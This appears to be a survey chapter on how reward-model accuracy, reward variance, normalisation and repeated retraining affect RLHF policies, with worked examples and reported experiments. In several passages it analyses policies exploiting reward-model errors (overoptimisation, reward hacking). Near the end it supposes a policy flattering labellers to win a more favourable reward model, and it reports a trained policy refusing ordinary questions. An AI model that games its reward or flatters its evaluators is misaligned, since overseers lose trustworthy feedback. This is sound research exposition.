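Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the spread of scores matters. Suppose a policy chooses among a few complete answers. It has an adjustable number for each, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of answer y is

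π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

where the average is over the policy's own answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above this average, and the push is proportional to the gap. If all the likely answers score about the same, every gap is small and the policy hardly changes. The objective is then said to be flat.

Reward variance is the average squared gap between an answer's score and the policy's average score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have very low reward variance.

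For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Close scores | Widely spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| Second-best answer | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Worst answer | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.20 |
| Gradient on the best answer's logit | 0.003 | 0.21 |

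The reward model with widely spread scores puts the last two answers in the wrong order, but it pushes the policy toward the best answer 63 times as strongly. If the answers are really worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy's average true reward starts at 0.5. One update with a step size of 1 raises it to 0.553 with the widely spread scores, but only to 0.501 with the close ones. The wrong order leaves the worst answer slightly more likely than the second-best, but this has little effect on the average true reward because both lose probability to the best answer.

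In a real language model, the gradient might start small and then grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance prevents this, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink as well. They show that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network. Time here means total training in the limit of very small steps. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises the minimum time tenfold, but the actual time can be much longer.

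### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy gives, so no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose a short proof and a worked example are equally good answers to a question. One reward model gives a high score only to the proof, and another gives a high score only to the example. A policy that often writes examples and almost never writes proofs learns quickly from the model that rewards examples. The model that rewards proofs gives nearly all of this policy's answers the same low score, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. The result is reversed for a policy that usually writes proofs.

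Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies with a separate logit for each answer. A reward model that works well at the start of training may therefore work badly later, even if its accuracy stays the same. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which could bring their scores closer together.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be one reason accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

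### The effect of labels on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a public reward model as the gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy before reinforcement learning and from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The gold model labeled all the pairs.

They also made a version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table gives the reward variance of each on the policy's initial answers, with all scores on a common scale.

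| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with closer scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

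The researchers trained policies with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE. Policies improved much more slowly with the gold reward whose scores were closer together than with the less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy improved the policy more than the ordinary gold reward did. With longer training, the true quality of policies trained against proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

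After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28, but two of the seven rewards were perfectly accurate by design and had low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Among the five proxies, variance rose along with accuracy on the policy's answers, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

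The table also supports labelling the policy's own answers. Training only on pairs from the policy, instead of only on public pairs, doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 7 points, but lowered accuracy on the public answers by 13 points. A public benchmark would therefore have scored the wrong reward model higher. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on public answers but low accuracy on the policy's answers gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimisation.

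In another experiment, several policies were trained against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. One gave the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match. High variance speeds up training towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highly.

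### What normalising the rewards changes

If a reward model's scores are too close together on every prompt, a developer can multiply them all by a constant. This won't help if the reward model separates some kinds of answer widely but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy writes.

For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example with three answers, this raises the gradients on the best answer from 0.003 and 0.21 to 0.41 and 0.47, which almost removes the disadvantage of close scores.

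But if every answer in a group gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and there are no differences to rescale. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that GRPO implementations then set every adjusted reward to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group's rewards. Normalising also can't correct a wrong ranking or help the policy find a good answer it never samples.

GRPO's reward normalization can also amplify noise. Suppose two equally good answers score 0.51 and 0.49 by chance. GRPO turns these scores into 1 and −1, just as it would if a correct answer scored 1 and an incorrect one scored 0. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to its reward variance.

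Experiments on dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards have given mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that omitting the division improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, as a reward model's scores are, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division sets a suitable step size for each prompt, and reports the clearest benefits on maths problems in the middle of training. A developer using a learned reward model therefore has reason to test both options.

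### Errors that do little harm

Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some errors barely affect training and others can speed it up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors can have these different effects.

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 30 per cent of the time, and bad ones otherwise. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.44. The softmax formula gives a push of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, on the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37, on the mediocre one. Training therefore makes the mediocre answer much more likely first, and the policy can keep favouring it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves directly towards the excellent one.

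An error is also usually harmless if the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore such errors. They trained four small policies against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

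Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very unlikely answers have little effect, but only for a limited amount of training. Longer training requires those answers to be rarer at the start. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a policy that has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Small average errors on the reference model's answers do not guarantee that this policy is good, because optimisation multiplies the weight of high-scoring answers.

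Suppose the reference model gives one kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others. With β at 0.1, that answer makes up 69 per cent of the optimal policy's output. If the score is wrong, a test on a few thousand of the reference model's answers could easily miss the error that ruins the policy. A long training run would have this problem, though a short one might avoid it.

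### RewardBench 2 and the match between models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a public benchmark can predict training results. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts were written by real users and had not been used in earlier tests. On most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

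In one experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers per prompt on standard tests of maths, coding and other skills. The models' scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, all starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model. The weakest reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. These policies roughly matched a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 across nine tests, up from 54.1 for the SFT model. Several of the successful reward models had trained for more than one epoch, so the usual limit of one epoch isn't always necessary.

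Results fell sharply when the reward model and policy were built from different models. The largest drop came in runs where the reward model was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model and the policy from Tulu 3, even though both derive from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. In these runs, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, and a weaker KL penalty did not fix this. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

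Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, rather than download the finished model. But they tested only one starting policy and did not establish why a mismatch between the reward model and the policy hurts. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia successfully trained Qwen3 policies with a reward model built from Qwen2.5, so a mismatch isn't always harmful. They also found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that the specific ways a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

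### Checking the reasons as well as the label

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on many such judgements could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

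Researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. When the reward models chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons 59 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B did so 40 per cent of the time.

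Lai and colleagues then calculated a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a reward model gets both the label and the reason right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward model's reasons agreed with them. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation was also above 0.9 for the fidelity score and below 0.4 for label accuracy.

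The size of this difference seems to depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the six policies trained with other reward models, the published averages give a correlation of 0.81 for label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for fidelity. RRM-32B had average accuracy but the lowest fidelity of the seven reward models, and its policy failed, so including it would sharply lower the correlation for accuracy.

Both 0.37 and 0.95 are imprecise estimates because they come from so few policies. The failure still matters because it didn't show up in label accuracy. A developer can't use this check directly on an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. The nearest equivalent is to vary an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content the same, and see whether the score changes.

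### Measuring the reward during training

Most of these studies measured accuracy before reinforcement learning began. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured reward quality throughout training, on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy gave to maths problems. The reward models had no access to the answer key that showed which answers were correct.

Researchers compared two rewards built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One was the probability of a correct answer from a specially trained output layer, and the other was based on the ordinary next-token probabilities. They calibrated both on answers from other models and then kept them fixed.

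The special layer's probabilities had an average error of 0.074 on the policy's changing answers, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary ones. When only one answer in a group of eight was correct, the special layer ranked it first 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary ones.

The trained policies differed less clearly. Accuracy on held-out maths problems rose from 72.2 per cent to 76.8 per cent with the special layer and to 75.5 per cent with the ordinary probabilities, and the gap between those two could be due to chance. A random reward gave 72.8 per cent. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that 57 per cent of the groups contained only correct or only incorrect answers, so a better ranking could help in fewer than half the groups.

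When they trained only on problems the policy usually failed, the special layer became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. It still ranked the answers well, but its scores averaged 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for incorrect ones, where an answer key would give 1 and 0. A reward that was well calibrated on one set of problems was less reliable on a harder set, even with the same starting policy.

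A reward model's calibration may not, by itself, be a good predictor of how well the policy performs. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-n results and 0.06 with PPO results.

### Choosing a reward model

These results conflict less than they seem to. Very inaccurate reward models usually give poor policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, a difference of a few benchmark points often has no visible effect on the policy. The outcome of reinforcement learning then depends more on whether the reward model ranks the policy's own answers correctly, whether it gives them clearly different scores, and whether the policy can exploit its errors. Best-of-n sampling from a fixed model depends mainly on ranking, so ordinary accuracy predicts its results better than those of reinforcement learning.

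A developer can check these properties in order, starting with those that take the fewest resources. Nobody has tested the full sequence below, but each step addresses a failure in one of the studies.

1. Use a public benchmark to remove weak candidates, and treat scores within a few points of each other as equal. If possible, retrain the best candidates from the policy's own SFT model, on prompts like those planned for reinforcement learning.

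2. Sample several answers per prompt from the current policy and have people compare some of them. Include pairs in which both answers are good. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 65 per cent has a standard error of 1.5 points, so small differences between candidates may be chance.

3. Put the candidates' scores on a common scale and calculate the variance for each prompt. Count the prompts on which all the answers score about the same. Then retrain a candidate with a different random seed to see whether its small score differences persist, since GRPO may otherwise amplify noise.

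4. Choose the highest-scoring answer from a large sample, such as 64 per prompt, and have people compare it with an ordinary answer. Look for a shared trick among the winners, such as extra length or lists. This uses no reinforcement learning and tests the kind of answer that training will make more common.

5. Train short policies against the two or three remaining candidates, with the same settings and more than one random seed. Have people compare the policies at several points in training. The candidates' own scores can't settle this, because of overoptimisation.

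The results apply only to the policy the developer tested. After substantial training, the developer should repeat the second and third steps on the new policy's answers. A drop in accuracy is a reason to collect new labels and retrain the reward model. If accuracy holds but the scores have moved closer together, the developer can first try different prompts or a different way of normalising the rewards.

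## Controlled tests of repeated retraining, 2025–2026

After collecting new labels, a developer must decide whether to replace the old labels or add to them, whether to keep using earlier reward models alongside the new one, and whether to restart the policy from the SFT model or continue from where it stopped. Anthropic and Meta made these choices in their products without publishing controlled comparisons. A 2025 study compared these options in simulation. A theoretical paper from May 2026 argued that retraining a reward model on the policy's own answers can reinforce its errors.

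### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, took a 410-million-parameter policy through four rounds of RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human judges. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most experiments and 160 million in the rest. Every round had the same steps:

1. The policy from the previous round (in round one, the SFT model) writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
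2. The gold model labels the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers assemble a training set from the labels collected so far and train a new proxy reward model on it for five epochs, always from the same starting model.
4. They use this reward model alone or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
5. They choose the policy's starting weights and train it with PPO for 6,000 steps on other prompts.

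The gold model scored the policy's responses to 2,000 further prompts throughout training. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds. Each seed took about 35 hours to train on one GPU and another 18 hours to score with the gold model, which helps explain why the policy was so small.

With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty barely constrained the policy. At a KL divergence of 200, the penalty was only 0.02 points. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero beyond that divergence.

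The most robust configuration kept all the labels and restarted the policy from the SFT model each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after normalizing both to zero mean and unit variance. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first. This measure can miss errors. If the gold model scores three answers 1, 0 and −1 and the proxy scores them −1, 0 and 1, the distributions are identical although the rankings are opposite.

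### Which labels to keep

To compare ways of using the labels, the researchers always restarted the policy from the SFT model and used only the newest reward model. They trained that reward model on the latest 1,000 labels, on 1,000 labels drawn equally from all rounds, or on every label so far. By the fourth round, all three methods prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Training on all the labels gave the best gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and the equal sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest labels alone.

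Keeping all the labels makes each retraining longer. With one pass through the data per round, the four rounds cover 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the other methods.

Retraining also gives the reward model both more labels and newer ones. Comparing runs helps separate the two effects.

| Reward model | Number of labels | Source of the labelled answers |
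|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | SFT model |
| Round four, latest labels | 1,000 | Policy from round three |
| Round four, mixed sample | 1,000 | SFT model and the policies from rounds one to three |
| Round four, all labels | 4,000 | SFT model and the policies from rounds one to three |
| Not tested | 4,000 | SFT model |

The first two reward models in the table had the same number of labels, and the published algorithm uses the same prompts in every round. The policy also started from the SFT model both times. The better result in round four is therefore good evidence that newer labels help by themselves. This is close to the clean test that was missing in 2022, but the labeller was simulated, and this was the only configuration run with just four seeds.

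The full set did better than the mixed sample, whose labels were similar in age but fewer in number. The full set was already ahead in round two, before the policies in the different runs had had much time to diverge, so having more labels also helped.

The untested combination matters for a developer's budget. A developer who can afford 4,000 labels could collect them over four rounds, or collect them all on the SFT model's answers and train the policy once, which would save three reinforcement learning runs. The study doesn't show which plan gives the better policy.

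It also did not test pairs that mix old and new answers. Both answers in each pair came from the same policy, so no label directly compared an SFT answer with one from an overoptimised policy, and the reward model could learn the relative level of the two groups only indirectly.

### Why old labels still matter after a restart

A policy that restarts from the SFT model writes ordinary answers again. The new reward model has to guide it from there, even if the latest labels cover only highly optimised answers.

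McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated the risk with a simulated running robot. They trained a reward model alongside one policy, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. When they gave the original policy up to eight times as much training, with the same number of labels, it improved but the new policies got worse. The extra training had concentrated the labels on good behaviour. The researchers suspect the reward model therefore learned too little about the steps from bad behaviour to good.

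The risk is probably smaller for language models, because an SFT model is a much better starting point than a random policy. A later experiment was also more encouraging. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on reward functions repaired with human feedback did nearly as well as possible in three simulated tasks. In one task, glucose monitoring, results got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair. A developer who restarts the policy therefore has some reason not to lengthen the run at the same time.

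### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

Some of the benefit of newer labels may be available without collecting any. A reward model that can't match people's preferences everywhere has to compromise, and its training data determine where it is most accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the old pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write:

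weight = [π(preferred) × π(rejected)] / [π_SFT(preferred) × π_SFT(rejected)].

Here π is the probability under the current policy and π_SFT is the probability under the SFT model. These weights can become extreme. If training has made both answers in a pair 17,000 times as likely, as in the earlier 200-token example, the pair has a weight of about 300 million and could dominate the loss. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power below 1, such as 0.1, which would turn 300 million into about 7.

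Retraining after every policy update would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain at intervals. Their method outperformed ordinary PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions. But reweighting can't show how people would judge a kind of answer that is missing from the old data, such as a 1,000-word answer if the SFT model never wrote one.

### Reward models from earlier rounds

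Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, these combinations did about as well as the newest reward model alone, and none matched a single reward model trained on all the labels, possibly because the older models keep the errors that retraining has fixed. If three old reward models score a padded answer at 3 and the newest scores it at −1, the mean is still 2.

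The minimum avoids this problem if the scores are on a common scale. With 160-million-parameter reward models, both the mean and the minimum improved considerably and by the fourth round came close to the results from keeping all the labels. Running four reward models on every answer still takes four times as much scoring, so keeping the labels is simpler unless a developer has lost access to them.

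### Where the policy restarts

Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the SFT model with continuing the last policy. They also tried a compromise that averages weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy.

The second round starts halfway between the SFT model and the first round's final policy when η is 0.5, and from that final policy when η is 1.

Continuing the last policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for staged retraining, continuing in this way should have produced a gain. The compromise improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. Neither method beat restarting from the SFT model within four rounds.

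*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had warned that reward model errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied answers. For example, suppose an overoptimised policy writes a padded answer 99.9 per cent of the time and a plain one 0.1 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 pairs of its answers, only about two will contain one of each, so the labels will provide very little evidence against padding. If an SFT model wrote each kind half the time, about 500 of its 1,000 pairs would contain one of each.

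Even a perfect reward model would then correct the overoptimised policy slowly. If it scores the plain answer at 1 and the padded one at −1, the gradient on the plain answer's logit is 0.002 for the overoptimised policy and 0.5 for the SFT model, so restarting from the SFT model makes the gradient 250 times larger.

The KL penalty doesn't pull a continued policy back either, because Wolf and colleagues measured the divergence from each round's own starting point. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied the effect of such a moving reference in methods that learn directly from preferences. In simplified form, let g be the gap in log probability between the best answer and the second-best, and suppose that each round of labels adds c to it. If the reference puts a share α on the last policy and the rest on a fixed model that treats both answers equally,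 then

new g = αg + c, which settles at c/(1 − α).

With c at 0.5 and a fixed reference (α = 0), the best answer ends up 1.6 times as likely as the second-best. With α at 0.9, it ends up 148 times as likely. With α at 1, the gap grows without limit, and the policy loses all variety even though every label is correct.

Preferences can also be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A moving reference can then make the policy swing between answers indefinitely. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns when they applied their equations repeatedly to small sets of preferences derived from human ratings, but they did not train a language model.

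### Larger models and human judges

Wolf and colleagues' models were tiny compared with deployed ones, so their ranking of the options may not hold at larger sizes. The differences between methods were smaller with the 160-million-parameter reward models, but two sizes are too few to extrapolate from. A small policy may also be unusually easy to damage. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning but tended to raise large models' scores.

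The weak KL penalty also affects the result. If a developer stops each round before true quality falls, the next round has less damage to undo, so continuing to train the last policy might work better than it did here.

Unlike people's standards, the gold model's never change. Old human labels may contradict new ones if the guidelines or annotators have changed, which would make keeping all the labels less useful. The gold model may also misjudge very unusual answers at high KL divergence, and no people checked its scores in the experiment.

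### The policy's influence on its next reward model

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that ordinary policy training doesn't account for its effect on future rewards. The policy generates the answers used to train its next reward model, so changing the policy also changes the future reward.

They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, a two-level problem in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads and the reward model follows. Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on answers from that policy. The derivation then takes five steps:

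1. Retraining gives the reward model the weights φ*(θ) that minimise L. They depend on θ because the policy wrote the answers.

2. After retraining, the policy's objective is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

3. θ affects F directly and through φ*, so the chain rule gives two terms:

   dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

4. At the minimum of L, the slope ∂L/∂φ is zero. It remains zero at the new minimum when θ changes slightly, so

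   L_φφ × (dφ*/dθ) + L_φθ = 0,

   where the subscripts denote second derivatives.

5. Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting it into step 3 gives

   dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) × L_φφ⁻¹ × L_φθ.

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which PPO estimates with the reward model held fixed. The rest is the steering term, which measures how the policy's answers will change the next reward model and how that change will affect the policy's reward.

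### An example with correct labels

Suppose θ is the length of the policy's answer, in hundreds of words, and the answer's true quality is 4θ − θ². Quality peaks at 4 when the answer has 200 words. The reward model has a single weight, φ, and scores an answer as φθ. Labellers report the true quality of the current answer, and retraining sets φ so that the score matches it exactly, which gives φ = 4 − θ.

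At 300 words, true quality is 3 and φ is 1, so the reward model scores the current answer correctly. But its score rises with length, and the usual gradient is +1 per 100 words. The steering term is −3, because each extra 100 words lowers φ by 1 and the length, in hundreds of words, is 3. The two terms add up to −2, the true slope of quality at that length.

Without the steering term, however often the reward model is retrained, the answer keeps growing until it is 400 words long, where φ reaches zero. True quality is also zero at that length, and another round of retraining would leave the reward model unchanged, so the loop is stable.

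Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse. In the example, the labels are correct and up to date, but the reward model is too simple and learns from only one length at a time. If it had a second weight, for θ², and kept labels for answers of 100 and 300 words, it would recover the true curve, and ordinary training would stop at 200 words. Both changes are needed, because the one-weight model would learn φ = 1.2 from those two labels and still score longer answers higher, and a single label can't determine two weights.

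### The proposed correction

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model. They replace this matrix with the identity and consider only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. When the labels give true quality U, the corrected reward is

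r − γ(r − U) × ‖∇r‖².

Here ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. For preference pairs, it replaces r − U with the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that an answer beats a reference answer.

This version needs the true preferences while the policy is training, which gives it a large advantage. If γ‖∇r‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is exactly U, and the policy would improve because it has a better reward, whether or not its influence on the next reward model matters.

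A second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update reduced an answer's predicted lead over the reference answer, the method treats the answer as overrated. Calculating the correction requires no labels beyond those used to train the reward model.

### The test on TruthfulQA

The researchers tested both versions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest reward, with or without the correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original chat model.

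Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the finished policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against FPO with estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

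The 54.6 per cent result is more relevant to practice, but the evidence for it is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between random seeds. The estimate itself seems reasonable, since it had the correct sign for 93 per cent of the candidate answers the researchers checked.

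The simulated preferences make the 63.2 per cent result hard to interpret. The frozen chat model chose whichever answer it assigned a higher probability, and the policy had started from the same model. A correction based on those preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The comparisons did not include the starting model or a run with an added KL penalty, so it is possible that standard training damaged the policy and FPO only limited the damage.

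The policy trained with true preferences also declined to answer some ordinary questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use. The judge had instructions to punish confident falsehoods, which probably favoured these refusals. All three policies scored about 49 per cent on MMLU, so there was no clear difference in general knowledge.

### How well the theory fits the experiments

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Without this, φ*(θ) may not be unique and the formula for its slope may fail. Neural reward models don't generally satisfy this assumption, and the ensemble experiments had already shown that the same labels can produce many different reward models.

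Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption in a smaller experiment, in which the policy chose a point in a 10-dimensional space and true quality peaked at one location. The loss curved downwards in at least one direction at each of the 81 checkpoints, so the guarantee behind the formula didn't hold. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which supports the approximation.

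In the same experiment, collapse depended on the width of the reward model's layers and the number of labels it kept. The original model had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on only the latest 50 of the 20,000 labels produced during the run. Standard training first approached the peak and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, even with the 50-label buffer. Keeping every label also let standard training approach the peak, but a buffer of 500 did not reliably help. Each result is an average over five seeds.

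These findings agree with Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep all the labels. But their standard loop improved each round without any steering term. Even reward models trained on only the latest labels led to better policies than in the first round, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT model. Continuing the last policy did fail, as the feedback-loop argument would suggest, but the loss of variety can also explain that failure, and nobody measured the steering term in those runs.

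The language model test was especially prone to the problem. Gauthier and colleagues froze the whole reward model except its last layer, which has fewer than 1,000 weights. Training could change how much each existing feature counted, but it couldn't create a new feature to separate a misleading answer from a good one. The reward model also learned from each comparison only once, as it arrived. Llama 2's reward models, by contrast, were far larger and were trained on all the earlier labels as well as new ones. The argument is therefore most relevant to developers who save compute by training only a small part of the reward model on recent data. No one has tested whether the steering term matters for a large, fully trained reward model.

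### When retraining corrects an error

Retraining should stop the reward model from overrating a kind of answer if people compare such answers with better ones and the model can learn the difference. Labels that compare the latest policy's answers with each other may not include those comparisons, because both answers in a pair can have the same fault. Pairing some of the policy's answers with SFT answers to the same prompts would add the missing comparisons, and would also help determine how old and new answers should score relative to each other.

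Retraining can entrench an error when the labels favour it, as with the copied sentences in the 2019 summarisation experiment. FPO would not help then and could make the error worse. The full gradient maximises the next reward model's score, which matches true quality only if the labels do. If labellers are easily flattered, a policy that accounts for retraining gains both a higher score now and a more favourable reward model later by flattering them.

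Before another round of reinforcement learning, a developer can test the retrained reward model on a few hundred human-labelled pairs, each with one answer from the SFT model and one from the last policy. If the reward model still prefers the faulty answers, the next policy will probably learn the same fault, even from a fresh start.

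## Updating the reward model at every training step, 2025–2026

Retraining in rounds leaves the reward model unchanged through thousands of policy updates, so the policy has time to find and exploit the reward model's errors. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead updated the reward model during the policy's training run, most of them at every step. Christiano and colleagues had done this with Atari games in 2017, but OpenAI's language model researchers soon stopped because it required labels in real time and made bugs hard to trace.

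The newer methods differ most in where their training signal comes from. Some collect new preference labels, some check answers against a known solution, and some rely on the reward model's own scores or on labels it has already learned from. An update can't give the reward model information about people's preferences that the training signal doesn't contain. Without new labels, an update may smooth out random errors or fit some kinds of answer better at the expense of others, but the reward model's consistent mistakes will pass into its new training data.

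### New labels for every batch

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a fourth procedure, information-directed exploration, alongside the offline, periodic and online procedures described earlier. It works like the online procedure, which never restarts the policy or the reward model, but it also chooses which answers to compare. All four procedures used the same 200,000 prompts, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and as the basis of the reward models.

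One step of the online procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random, for each prompt.
2. The reward model makes one update on the 64 choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The policy learns from each labelled pair, and from the pair that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16.
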